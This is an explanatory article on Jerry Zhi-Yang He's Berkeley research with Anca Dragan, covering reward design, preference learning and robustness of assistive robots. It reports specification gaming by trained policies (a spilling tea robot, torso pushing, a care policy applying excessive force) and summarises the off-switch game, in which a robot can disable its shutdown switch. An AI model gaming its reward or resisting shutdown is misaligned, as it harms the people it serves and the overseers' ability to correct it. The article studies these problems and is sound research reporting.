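# Jerry Zhi-Yang He: career and research at UC Berkeley with Anca Dragan

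## Education, laboratory and collaborators in the public record

Jerry Zhi-Yang He is a machine learning and robotics researcher who published papers from the University of California, Berkeley, between 2021 and 2025. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who works on robots and other AI systems that interact with people, co-authored all of them. The papers address much the same problem in machines meant to serve people, from care robots to language models. The goals designers give these machines leave things out, people behave in ways that did not appear in training, and what suits one user may not suit the next.

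Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, and a household example is enough to explain it. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to carry a cup of tea from the kitchen to the sofa. The engineer writes a reward function, a rule that scores the robot's behaviour and that the robot tries to maximise: 10 points when the cup arrives, minus 1 point for every second on the way. The robot also needs a policy, a rule that fixes what it does in each situation, such as how fast to roll when the cup is full and the sofa is two metres off. Reinforcement learning means training the policy by trial and error to earn more reward. The robot makes a trip, collects its score and shifts the policy towards the actions that scored well, usually over many thousands of trips in simulation. In symbols, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

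$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action the robot takes in it, and $R$ is the reward function.

A careful trip takes 10 seconds and scores 0. A dash takes 4 seconds, spills half the tea on the carpet and scores 6. Reinforcement learning will settle on the dash without any malfunction, because the engineer forgot to include spilling in the score. An 8-point penalty for a spill lowers the dash's score to −2, so the careful trip wins, at least until the robot encounters something else the engineer forgot. The person on the sofa can also cause problems. Someone who reaches for the cup early, or whose hand shakes, can put the robot in situations its training did not prepare it for. Someone else may prefer to wait a minute for cooler tea.

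Jerry He's *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) is about finding, before anyone deploys a robot, the situations in which its written reward function goes wrong. Two papers from 2022 and 2023 are about assistive robots and how their users' movements can differ, for example when a user's hand shakes. *Context Steering* (2025) is also about differences between users, but with a language model instead of a robot.

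### A probable start at Stanford

Jerry He's career may have begun a few years earlier, in computer vision. In 2018, Xia, Zamir and colleagues published *Gibson Env*, which presented a simulator for robots that navigate by sight. The paper marks a Zhiyang He of Stanford University as one of three equal contributors. The team list on the project's website, *Gibson Environment*, spells the name "Zhi-Yang He". The same name appears on *3D Scene Graph*, which Iro Armeni and colleagues presented at a computer vision conference in 2019.

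This is probably the Berkeley researcher. The spelling on the website matches the second half of "Jerry Zhi-Yang He", the subject is close (agents that learn to act inside a simulator), and the dates fit, with Stanford papers in 2018 and 2019 and the first Berkeley paper in 2021. Amir Zamir and Jitendra Malik, who both worked on Gibson, also had Berkeley affiliations, so the groups were in contact. But the name is not unique, and this evidence is weaker than a curriculum vitae that lists both sets of papers. A Stanford address on a paper also would not show which degree, if any, its author earned there.

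Gibson addresses a problem for any research done in simulation, including most of the Berkeley work. Training a robot in the physical world is slow and breaks expensive machines. Training it in a simulator with artificial rooms is cheap, but the robot may learn to handle images that don't resemble real rooms. Xia and colleagues built their simulator from scans of 572 real buildings, with 1,447 floors and about 211,000 square metres in total. The scans are sparse, so the software has to construct views from places where there was no camera. It takes the nearest panoramic photographs with depth readings, projects their points into the new viewpoint, discards points that a nearer surface should hide, and blends the rest. A neural network then repairs the holes and stitching marks. A physics engine simulates the robot's body, so it can fall downstairs or hit a wall.

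The repaired pictures still differ from photographs. The team's way round this was to train another network, which they named Goggles, to alter real camera images until they look like Gibson's pictures. Write $I_s$ for a view assembled from the scans, $I_t$ for the real photograph from the same spot, $f$ for the repair network, $u$ for Goggles and $D$ for a measure of how different two images are. Training minimises

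$$L = \mathbb{E}[D(f(I_s), I_t)] + \mathbb{E}[D(f(I_s), u(I_t))]$$

The left-hand term pulls Gibson's pictures towards photographs, and the right-hand term lets the two meet partway. Without the left-hand term the networks could cheat by turning every image into the same blank. A robot trained in Gibson then looks at the real world through Goggles. Xia and colleagues trained agents to avoid obstacles, to navigate to distant targets and to climb stairs by sight. They limited their claims to vision and warned against extending them to other aspects of simulation, such as the physics. (The scans carry no information about materials, so friction, for one, is a modelling assumption.)

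Armeni and colleagues used the same collection of buildings for *3D Scene Graph*. They proposed storing a scanned building as a graph with layers for the building, its rooms, the objects in them and the cameras that photographed them, linked by relations such as which room a chair is in. Because labelling all this by hand is tedious, they ran existing image detectors over many views of each space and kept the labels that were consistent across views, so people had less to correct.

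### The Berkeley papers and their authors

The record is firmer from 2021 on. The bibliography page *Jerry Zhi-Yang He* has seven entries but covers five works, because two are listed both as preprints and, under new titles, as conference papers. Three of the works appeared at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) and two at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences.

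| Year | Paper | Venue | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Assisted Robust Reward Design* | CoRL | Anca Dragan |
| 2022 | *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* | CoRL | Aditi Raghunathan, Daniel S. Brown, Zackory Erickson, Anca Dragan |
| 2023 | *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* | ICLR | Jeremy Tien, Zackory Erickson, Anca Dragan, Daniel S. Brown |
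| 2023 | *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* | CoRL | Zackory Erickson, Daniel S. Brown, Anca Dragan |
| 2025 | *Context Steering* | ICLR | Sashrika Pandey, Mariah Schrum, Anca Dragan |

Jerry He is the first author of four of these. The exception is the causal confusion paper, which Jeremy Tien led, and which tests an obvious reply to the engineer with the tea robot: do not write a reward function at all, and let people show what they want by choosing. A person watches two clips of robot behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one. After many such choices a learning program looks for a reward function that would make them likely, usually on the assumption that

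$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

where $R(A)$ is the total reward of clip A. If the two clips earn the same reward, the choice is a coin toss, and the further apart they are, the more reliably the person picks the better one.

Tien and colleagues studied cases in which the learned reward function predicted new choices with very little error, yet the robot trained on it did badly. The cause is correlation. If the tea robot's arm happens to be raised in every good clip, a function that rewards raised arms will predict people's choices about as well as one that rewards delivered tea. The difference appears only when a policy maximises the learned reward, which takes the robot into situations unlike any in the clips, where the learned reward is high and the true reward is low. In their experiments, irrelevant features in the data, mistakes in the stated preferences and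 information that the learner could not observe all made this worse. The tasks were simulated, so the results do not show how often this happens in deployed products, but they do show that predicting preferences accurately does not guarantee a good reward function.

The co-authors had different specialities. Zackory Erickson, of Carnegie Mellon University, works on caregiving robots and led the development of Assistive Gym, a physics simulator for robots that physically assist people. Daniel S. Brown, who was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley before joining the University of Utah, studies how robots learn goals from human input. Aditi Raghunathan, also of Carnegie Mellon, studies the robustness of machine learning models, meaning how well they perform on data unlike their training data. Sashrika Pandey and Mariah Schrum worked on *Context Steering* at Berkeley, where Schrum was a postdoctoral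 researcher with a background in human-robot interaction.

The dates of Jerry He's doctoral study are harder to establish than the dates of the papers. The bibliography page has a category for doctoral theses but lists none. *Ph.D. Dissertations*, a reposted list of Berkeley dissertations from 2026 with their advisors, does not include Jerry He, but anyone who finished in 2025 or before would be on an earlier list. Neither source gives a starting date or a position after Berkeley.

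### The InterACT Lab and CHAI

Dragan earned a first degree in computer science at Jacobs University Bremen and a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People*, and founded the InterACT Lab at Berkeley. The lab's research has widened over the years. As an assistant professor, Dragan described algorithms for human-robot interaction in a biography titled *Anca Dragan*, with applications in assistive robots, manufacturing and autonomous cars. The idea was that a robot that performs well alone may perform badly next to a person, so its behaviour has to take the person's into account. CITRIS, a University of California technology institute, lists AI alignment among the lab's core problems in its own profile, also titled *Anca Dragan*. Alignment here means getting a system to do what people actually want, by learning from their feedback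 and modelling how they make decisions. The systems now include language models and recommendation systems. Jerry He's papers also moved from robots in 2021 to language models by 2024, though that does not show who influenced whom.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is separate from the InterACT Lab, but Dragan holds a post in each. CHAI is a research centre at Berkeley led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, with faculty at several other universities, and it works on keeping AI systems beneficial to people. In a speaker profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, Dragan reports still being a co-principal investigator of CHAI, one of the senior researchers who share responsibility for its work.

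Some of the ideas behind Jerry He's papers came out of this overlap. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), advised by Dragan, Russell and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. In 2016 the four described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal problem in which a robot has to work out a person's goal while the person helps by teaching it. A year later they analysed an "off-switch game", in which a person may want to turn a robot off and the robot can disable the switch. According to CHAI's summary, uncertainty about the value of outcomes makes the robot more likely to let itself be turned off. A robot that is certain of its goal has no reason to consider the person's judgement, but one that is unsure what the person values can treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something bad, which gives it a reason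 to allow the shutdown.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and others applied similar reasoning to written reward functions in inverse reward design, a method that treats the written function as evidence about what its designer meant. Jerry He and Dragan built *Assisted Robust Reward Design* on that method, so his work has an intellectual connection to CHAI through Dragan.

Jerry He is not listed in any section of CHAI's *Our People* page, which covers current researchers, graduate students, alumni, and present and former interns. The omission carries some weight because the page includes other students of Dragan's. Dragan advised two of them, Micah Carroll and Lawrence Chan, together with Russell. A third, Jessy Lin, has Daniel Klein and Dragan as advisors in *Ph.D. Dissertations*, so a student did not need Russell as an advisor to appear. But the omission could be an oversight, because the page is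 not carefully maintained. It lists Lin and another student, Hanlin Zhu, as current doctoral students, although both have dissertations on the 2026 list, and some of its biographies are plainly years old. Still, Dragan's post at CHAI is not evidence that everyone in the InterACT Lab belonged to CHAI, and it is safer to describe Jerry He as a Berkeley researcher who worked with one of its co-principal investigators.

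## Experiments with a simulated reward designer

The engineer with the tea robot saw tea on the carpet and added a penalty for spilling. In practice, designers repeatedly test a reward function in a few situations, find one where the robot misbehaves, and revise the function. The current version is a proxy reward, the designer's latest attempt to write down what they want. An environment where it produces unwanted behaviour is an edge case. A robot normally treats each version as the complete and final goal, even if the designer has already discarded earlier ones. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, Jerry He and Dragan (2021) objected to this and proposed a robot that uses every version as evidence about the intended reward and chooses which situations the designer should look at next based on its remaining uncertainty.

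The idea dates from 2020, when Dragan and Jerry He gave a talk titled *Assistive Robust Reward Design*. They presented successive reward functions as versions 1.0 to 4.0, treating each as further evidence, and showed simulated cars that crashed or braked to a halt. A workshop paper by Jerry He and Dragan (2020) used the same core method as the conference paper and a similar driving task, with 11 reward features instead of six. The two of them were its only human designers, and they answered the robot's queries without knowing which algorithm had produced each one. For the conference paper, they recruited 14 robotics experts.

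### Inverse reward design

The method is based on inverse reward design. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues explained the idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) with the example of a robot that crosses a map to reach a target. Its designer prefers dirt paths to grass and tests the reward function only on maps made up of those two terrains. When the robot later meets lava, the reward function, taken literally, gives it no reason to go round. But a function with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on the lava-free maps, so the designer's choice carries no information about lava, and the robot should be unsure about it.

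Jerry He and Dragan write the probability that a designer chooses a particular proxy as

$$P_{\text{design}}(\tilde w \mid w^*, \mathcal{M}) \propto e^{\,\beta \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde w, M})}$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the weights of the intended reward function and $\tilde w$ for those of the proxy. $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of environments the designer had in mind, and $M$ is one of these environments, a road with its cars and cones but without a reward. The trajectory $\xi_{\tilde w, M}$ is the path the robot takes in $M$ when it maximises the proxy, and $R_{w^*}$ scores that path by the intended reward. The number $\beta$ measures how reliable the designer is. At $\beta = 0$ the designer picks a proxy at random, and at a high value almost always picks one that leads to the best available behaviour. Behaviour outside $\mathcal{M}$ does not enter the formula.

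Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the posterior, the robot's belief about the intended reward once it has seen the proxy:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \mathcal{M}) \propto P(w)\,\frac{e^{\,\beta \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} R_w(\xi_{\tilde w, M})}}{Z(w)}$$

$w$ is any candidate for the intended reward, and $P(w)$ is the prior, which is uniform in the experiments. $Z(w)$ sums the exponential term over all the proxies the designer could have written. Without it, a candidate could be judged likely simply because it gives every trajectory a high score. Computing $Z(w)$ exactly would require planning a trajectory for every possible proxy, so both papers estimate it from a sample.

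### Choosing what to show the designer

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) had treated the training environment as fixed. In Jerry He and Dragan's method the robot adds to it, one environment per round. It stores its posterior as 500 sampled candidate reward functions and draws 64 possible environments at random from the development set. It then gives each environment $M$ a score for expected information gain:

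$$f(M) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w'}\left[H(w \mid \tilde w', M)\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty (in bits if the logarithms are base 2), and $\tilde w'$ is the revised proxy the designer might write after seeing $M$. The score is the robot's current uncertainty minus the uncertainty it expects to have after the designer replies. To keep the sum manageable, Jerry He and Dragan had the robot assume that the designer would reply with the intended reward itself, and found that this worked well. The robot also looks only one round ahead. Even with these simplifications, 500 rewards in 64 environments make 32,000 planning problems, and each proposal took about four minutes on a cloud machine.

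The designer gets the highest-scoring environment and revises the reward. In "joint" mode, the revised reward has to work in every environment so far. In "independent" mode, it only has to work in the new one, which is easier for the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) introduced the independent approach. The robot then weights each of its 500 candidates by how well it explains the revision and resamples them, keeping more copies of those that explain it well and dropping those that explain it poorly.

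Some uncertainty about the reward function always remains when the car has to drive. In the simulations, the car plans with the posterior mean, the average of the remaining candidate reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had rejected this approach because it ignores the uncertainty the robot has measured. Their robot planned for the worst reward function among its samples. This kept it out of lava, though they admitted it would also keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. Jerry He and Dragan use the uncertainty to choose questions, but not to make the car drive more cautiously.

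To illustrate both steps with an invented example, suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely and differ only in the penalty for hitting cones, 1 point in one and 9 in the other. Swerving around the cones loses 5 points under both. The robot has 1 bit of uncertainty about which reward is right.

On a road without cones, both rewards produce the same driving, so the designer's reply provides 0 bits of information. With cones in the lane, a car with the mild penalty drives through them and a car with the severe penalty swerves. The reply then provides 1 bit if the designer never makes mistakes. For a fallible designer, choosing the wrong reward loses 4 points whichever of the two is right, so by the formula, the chance of choosing correctly is $1/(1+e^{-4\beta})$. At $\beta = 1$, that chance is 98% and the reply provides 0.87 bits. At $\beta = 0.25$, it is 73% and the reply provides only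 0.16 bits.

Before a designer replies, the average penalty is 5 points, so a car that plans with the average rates hitting the cones and swerving equally. A car that plans for the worst case swerves. If the less reliable designer then chooses the severe penalty, the average rises to 6.8 and both cars swerve.

### The merging experiment

In the test task, a car on a simulated three-lane highway has to merge into the leftmost lane past two other vehicles, which drive at constant speed, and two traffic cones. Its reward is a weighted sum of six features: deviation from a goal speed, steering and acceleration effort, distance from the centre of the target lane, closeness to other vehicles, closeness to obstacles, and straying past the fences at the edge of the road. Changing the positions of the vehicles and cones gave about 274,000 development environments, from which the robot could draw its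 proposals, and about 91,000 deployment environments, which it did not see in advance. In the deployment environments, the other vehicles are nearer the car and the task is harder on average.

Jerry He and Dragan fixed one set of weights as the truth and simulated the designer with a program that drew proxies according to $P_{\text{design}}$. Over nine rounds, they compared their method with two other ways of picking the next environment. One picked at random, and the other picked the most crowded roads, using a difficulty score that sums the inverse distance to each vehicle and cone. They also compared the posterior mean with the latest proxy, taken literally. The main text describes six random initial environments and the appendix five random seeds, so the number of runs is slightly uncertain.

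They measured relative regret on 500 sampled deployment environments:

$$\text{regret}(w) = \frac{r_{\max} - r_w}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

where $r_w$ is the true reward earned by a car that plans with $w$, $r_{\max}$ is what it would earn by planning with the true weights, and $r_{\min}$ is the worst possible result in that environment. A perfect car scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The information-seeking method had lower regret than random choice, the crowding score and the literal proxy, in both joint and independent mode (p < 0.05). Jerry He and Dragan published the regret as curves without a table of values, so the ordering is clearer than the size of the advantage.

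They also divided the regret in each proposed environment by the average regret across deployment, to see whether the proposals were edge cases. Their method again scored highest, although it never searches for failures directly. This is probably because the current reward is often wrong where plausible rewards disagree about what to do. In one environment the method proposed, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles. The crowding score kept producing similar dense scenes, which earlier revisions had probably already dealt with.

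### Simulated and real designers

The main argument for using a simulated designer is that regret can only be calculated if the intended reward is known, and nobody knows it for a real designer. The simulated designer also responds to every method by the same rule, so any difference in regret should come from the choice of environments.

The weakness is that the program makes mistakes according to the same formula the robot uses to interpret them, though with a different $\beta$. Jerry He and Dragan gave the program a $\beta$ of 0.1 divided by the number of environments, while the robot assumed a $\beta$ of 1, at least ten times too high. So the method coped with a designer much less reliable than the robot's model assumed. The experiment does not test other kinds of mistake, such as misreading a scene, or cover designers who realize on seeing an odd situation that they want something different.

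The study with 14 experts fills part of this gap. All came from the researchers' own institution. After ten minutes to get used to the features, they revised rewards over four rounds for each of the three methods, producing 36 designs, or 12 per method. There was no true reward to compare against, so Jerry He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as those against colliding, leaving the track and speeding. The information-seeking method led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated how the car behaved in the proposed environments. Some of the worst-rated behaviour broke none of the seven rules, including several near misses with another vehicle. A search for rule violations, which is common in industry, would not have found those cases. The study is small and uses the same simplified merge task, but the study is the better evidence that people can use the method.

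The method also assumes that the six features cover everything the designer cares about. If the designer cares about wet roads but no feature records them, all 500 candidate rewards treat a wet road like a dry one. Wetness then adds nothing to a road's score, so the robot has no reason to propose a wet one. The simulation could not reveal this problem because its true reward used the same six features. Jerry He and Dragan let designers add features as they go, and the robot then recalculates its posterior from every earlier proxy using the longer list. This helps only after somebody notices that a feature is missing.

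Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that their method cannot be expected to work unless the candidates include something close to the true reward. In one test, though, their robot had 50 raw sensor readings and no lava feature, and it still tended to avoid lava. That result depended on worst-case planning, which the merging car does not use. Language models can now propose the features. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had one model play a stakeholder and another a facilitator. The two drafted features in conversation, and an algorithm then learned the weights from preferences between imagined outcomes. This gave better-aligned rewards than asking a model to write the whole function. Asking for the whole function often worked no better with an extremely detailed description of the goal than with none.

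The assumption that designers are nearly optimal looks weaker. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to write rewards for a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. In 53% of cases the reward failed to encode the task, so a perfect optimiser would have behaved in ways the expert did not want, even in the environment the expert was designing for. Many of these experts judged how good each situation was on its own, while the algorithm adds rewards up over time. This error is systematic, and lowering $\beta$ only accounts for random errors. Booth and colleagues still took their results as support for Jerry He and Dragan's approach, since designers who make such mistakes need tools that expose them.

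Two papers examined how much a wrong model of a person matters when inferring a reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that small biases in a person's behaviour, if chosen by an adversary, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In the experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021), however, assuming by default that people make random errors of the $\beta$ kind did far more damage than the irrationality itself, including in a driving task. Both papers deal mainly with rewards inferred from what people do, so they apply to a designer's written rewards only by analogy.

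### Reward revision with language models

In much of the research from 2025 and 2026, a language model drafts and revises the reward function. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a simulator and a written instruction, such as to walk up to a package and push it to a target. The model splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions as code, and a standard algorithm trains a policy on each. The model then examines videos of the results, scores each subtask, diagnoses the failures and revises the best reward function, for five rounds. In one run, a humanoid robot moved the package to the target by leaning on it with its torso. The model detected the weak hand contact and changed the code so that pushing earned reward only when both hands touched the package.

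Another language model rated how well the robots followed their instructions on four whole-body tasks. Lee and colleagues' system scored 0.70. Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards using only numerical statistics, scored 0.47, and rewards written by people scored 0.25. Lee and colleagues' system had a success rate of 0.42, slightly below Eureka's.

This approach automates the writing and revising, and it relaxes the assumption about features, because a model that writes code can add a missing term. It does not choose the environments, which are already specified for each task. It searches over reward functions, whereas Jerry He and Dragan's robot searches for the untried situation that would reveal most about what the designer wants. Lee and colleagues present their system as an improvement on Eureka and do not claim to build on inverse reward design, so the similar cycle of revision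 is not evidence of influence.

Someone must also still judge the robots' behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six automated methods, including Lee and colleagues', with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Two of its authors watched clips and rated whether the robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark scores on table-top manipulation but at only 0.36 on simulated care tasks, where success can depend on forces that a video does not show. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

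## Experiments with simulated and live recipients of robot help

In the merging task, the other vehicles kept a constant speed whatever the car did, but a care robot helps someone who moves and reacts, and who may not behave like anyone in its training. Two of Jerry He's papers address this problem. In the 2022 paper, a robot uses a person's movements to work out how to help them. In the 2023 paper, a program searches for believable human movements that make a trained robot fail. The robots in both papers learn from simulated people, so they may not work with a person who behaves differently.

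### Assistive Gym

Both papers use *Assistive Gym*, a simulator by Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019). It has six tasks: scratching an itch, washing someone in bed, giving a drink, feeding, dressing, and lifting an arm back onto a bed. The simulated person has 40 movable joints and may have a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of motion. The robot earns points for progress and loses them for things a person would probably dislike, such as spilled water or a force above 10 newtons near the target.

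The main task in Jerry He's experiments is itch scratching. The person sits in a wheelchair with a robot arm mounted on it, and the robot has to touch the right spot on the person's arm with a scratching tool. In both papers, only the person knows where the itch is, so the robot has to infer it from how the person moves.

The simulated person also needs a policy, and Assistive Gym can train the person and the robot together with one reward function, a procedure called co-optimisation. Erickson and colleagues found that, across five tasks, the best robot's success rate averaged 83% with a person trained to move in this way and 53% with one who sat still. Some of that gain comes from the person helping, for instance by turning an arm so that the robot can reach underneath. But the simulated person learns to suit the robot it trains with, which a new person has not had the chance to do.

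### Inferring how to help a new person

Jerry He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, trained the robot with a whole population of simulated people. They had in mind users with partial use of their arms, as can happen after a spinal cord injury or with multiple sclerosis. To make the people differ, they moved the itch around and changed how much effort the person was willing to make. Each pair of policies, $\pi_H$ for the person and $\pi_R$ for the robot, maximised

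$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t) - c_p\,\lVert a^H_t\rVert^2\right]$$

where $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the robot's actions and $c_p$ is the penalty for the person's effort. (The paper prints the last term with a plus sign but describes it as a penalty.) When $c_p$ is high, the person moves less and tends to hold the itch out for the robot instead of scratching it.

The researchers then divided the arm area into quarters. They used people with itches in three of the quarters for training (the "in-distribution" group) and people with itches in the fourth to test generalisation (the "out-of-distribution" group). The task had three versions, in rising order of difficulty: itches along a line, itches anywhere in the area, and itches anywhere combined with three levels of effort.

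The method, which they named PALM, gives the robot a latent representation of the person, a short list of numbers that summarises how that person behaves. An encoder, which is a neural network that reads sequences, takes in the last four time steps of the robot's observations, the person's movements and the robot's own actions. It turns them into four numbers, $z$. A second network, the decoder, tries to predict the person's next movement from $z$. Training minimises

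$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert D_\phi(z) - a^H_{t+1}\rVert^2 + c_{\text{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(E_\theta(z;\tau)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the error in the decoder's prediction, $D_\phi(z)$, of the person's next action, $a^H_{t+1}$. In the other term, $E_\theta(z;\tau)$ is the encoder's output for the recent history $\tau$, and KL measures how far that output is from $\mathcal{N}$, a standard bell-shaped distribution. The weight $c_{\text{KL}}$ sets how heavily this difference is penalized. The KL term keeps the representations close together, so that people who behave alike tend to get similar numbers.

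The robot chooses its action from its current observation and $z$. Its policy trains at the same time as the encoder, because a better robot provokes more informative reactions from people. The policy also learns to imitate an expert robot that knows where the itch is. Imitation has ten times the weight of reinforcement learning in the training objective, and itch scratching did not work without imitation.

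A real user would not score every movement the robot makes, so the robot cannot keep learning from reward once it is in use. It can still compare its predictions with what the person does. After 25 episodes with a new person, PALM makes one to five small corrections to the encoder and decoder to reduce the prediction error, without changing the robot's policy.

In a toy task, a robot arm has to move a person, drawn as a point on a plane, to a hidden target. When the robot makes contact, the person pushes at right angles to the direction of the target, which reveals the target. The people in the training data had targets in three quarters of the possible directions. In the researchers' plot of the latent representations, PALM arranged these people in a ring with a gap, and the new people fell partly into the gap. None of the rival methods recovered the ring.

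The table compares PALM's reward before any adaptation with that of a recurrent network that has no separate latent representation. A score of 1 would match an oracle, a robot with access to the hidden information.

| Task | PALM, in-distribution | PALM, out-of-distribution | Recurrent network, in-distribution | Recurrent network, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a hidden target | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
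| Itch on a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Itch anywhere | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Itch anywhere, varied effort | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

PALM has the higher score with new people in every row. On the hardest version, it gets only about a third of the oracle's reward even with people it trained on, so unfamiliar people are not its only difficulty. Adaptation adds 0.01 to 0.05, which exceeds the variation between training runs only on the hardest version.

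Jerry He and colleagues also compared PALM with three methods that learn a latent representation. RMA, designed for walking robots, encodes facts about the environment such as friction, but they had it encode the position of the itch instead. LILI and RILI learn by predicting rewards. PALM generalised better than all three in itch scratching, though the paper shows the margins only in a chart. RILI and a simple network without memory came closest when the itches lay on a line, but fell behind as the people became more varied.

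It is less clear why PALM leads. Jerry He and colleagues attribute much of the lead to predicting people's movements. When they removed the prediction term, the out-of-distribution score for reaching dropped from 0.38 to 0.30. In itch scratching the score hardly changed, and with itches on a line it rose slightly, from 0.48 to 0.50. Training the encoder first and then freezing it lowered scores much more, to 0.21, 0.15 and 0.11 on the three versions. So for itch scratching, training the encoder and the policy together mattered most. The robot still needs prediction to adapt without a reward.

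PALM also performed best in a bed-bathing task, in which the robot had to find and clean a patch of forearm, but its lead was smaller. A robot that just keeps touching the forearm can do well in this task if the person turns the arm to help.

These results are evidence that the robot can handle an itch in a new place. However, the new simulated people were generated in the same way as the earlier ones, and no live person took part. Jerry He and colleagues say that generating realistic human motion is an unsolved problem. They also expected PALM to fail with a person who acted against it, because it has no safe behaviour to fall back on.

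### From simulated people to live ones

An earlier experiment had shown that robots trained in simulation can do much worse with live people. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) put eight able-bodied volunteers aged 19 to 24 into the simulator through a virtual reality headset. They used their own head and hands to move the simulated person's body while a virtual robot tried to feed them, give them a drink, scratch an itch or wash an arm. The robots had trained with simulated people who held still. One robot, the Jaco arm, succeeded in 46% of fully simulated trials and 16% of trials with the volunteers. Another, the PR2, did about as well in both.

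The main causes were that all the simulated men in training had the same height, as did all the simulated women, and that none of them bent at the waist. After the researchers varied torso height and waist angle in training, the Jaco's success rate with volunteers rose to 37%. The revised policies scored about the same as the originals in simulation, so simulated trials of the old kind would not have revealed the improvement. The revised policies were still designed for a cooperative person, and Erickson and colleagues called for research on people who are uncooperative or adversarial.

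### Searching for natural movements that cause failures

*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (Jerry He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tests assistive robots by searching for human movements that make them fail. A simple approach is to train a simulated person to cause failures. According to the project page, that person learns to hide the arm so that the robot cannot reach the itch. Few people who want an itch scratched would do this, so the failure reveals little about the robot. When the simulated person also had to move naturally, the search found a more worrying failure, in which a small jerk of the arm sent the robot spinning. Like the 2021 work on edge cases, this research aims to find failures before anyone gets hurt, but it searches over human movements instead of roads.

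The method, RIGID, starts with a finished robot policy $\pi_R$ and the simulated person it learned to help, $\pi_H$. It then looks for an adversarial person:

$$\tilde\pi_H = \arg\max_{\pi'_H}\Big[-R(\pi_R, \pi'_H) - \lambda\, D_f(\pi'_H \,\Vert\, \pi_H)\Big]$$

$\pi'_H$ is any candidate policy for the person, and $R(\pi_R, \pi'_H)$ is the robot's expected total reward with that person. The minus sign means that the candidate scores higher when the robot's reward is lower. $D_f$ measures how far the candidate's behaviour is from the original person's, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. At $\lambda = 0$ the candidate is scored only on lowering the robot's reward, while at a very high $\lambda$ it copies the original person.

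RIGID cannot compute $D_f$ directly, so it trains a discriminator, a neural network that learns to output −1 for the original person's movements and +1 for the adversary's. If the discriminator cannot distinguish them, its best output is 0. RIGID uses the average square of this output as its estimate of $D_f$. It trains the adversary and the discriminator alternately, one step each. After training, a policy's naturalness is the share of its movements that the discriminator classifies as the original person's.

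Repeating the search with different values of $\lambda$ traces the natural-adversarial frontier, the set of human behaviours that best trade off being human-like against making the robot perform badly. Suppose the search produces three human policies with (naturalness, robot reward) scores of (0.9, 80), (0.6, 40) and (0.5, 60). The policy at (0.5, 60) is off the frontier because the one at (0.6, 40) is more natural and lowers the robot's reward further. The other two are on it because neither beats the other on both measures.

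The choice of $\lambda$ determines which of them the search finds. If we use 1 minus naturalness as a rough substitute for $D_f$, the policy at (0.9, 80) scores $-80 - 0.1\lambda$ and the one at (0.6, 40) scores $-40 - 0.4\lambda$. The second policy, which is more damaging, scores higher when $\lambda$ is below about 133, and the first, which is more natural, scores higher above that. The policy at (0.5, 60) scores $-60 - 0.5\lambda$, which is never the highest.

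In practice, naturalness tends to jump as $\lambda$ rises, so RIGID tries more values of $\lambda$ where the jump is largest. Each frontier took 54 training runs and about 650 hours of processor time. The area under the frontier summarises the robot's robustness in a single number. A small area means that only unnatural behaviour does much harm.

Jerry He and colleagues used it to compare four ways of training the robot:

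| Training method | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success with natural simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, then failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |
| Several simulated people at once | 0.584 | 83% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |

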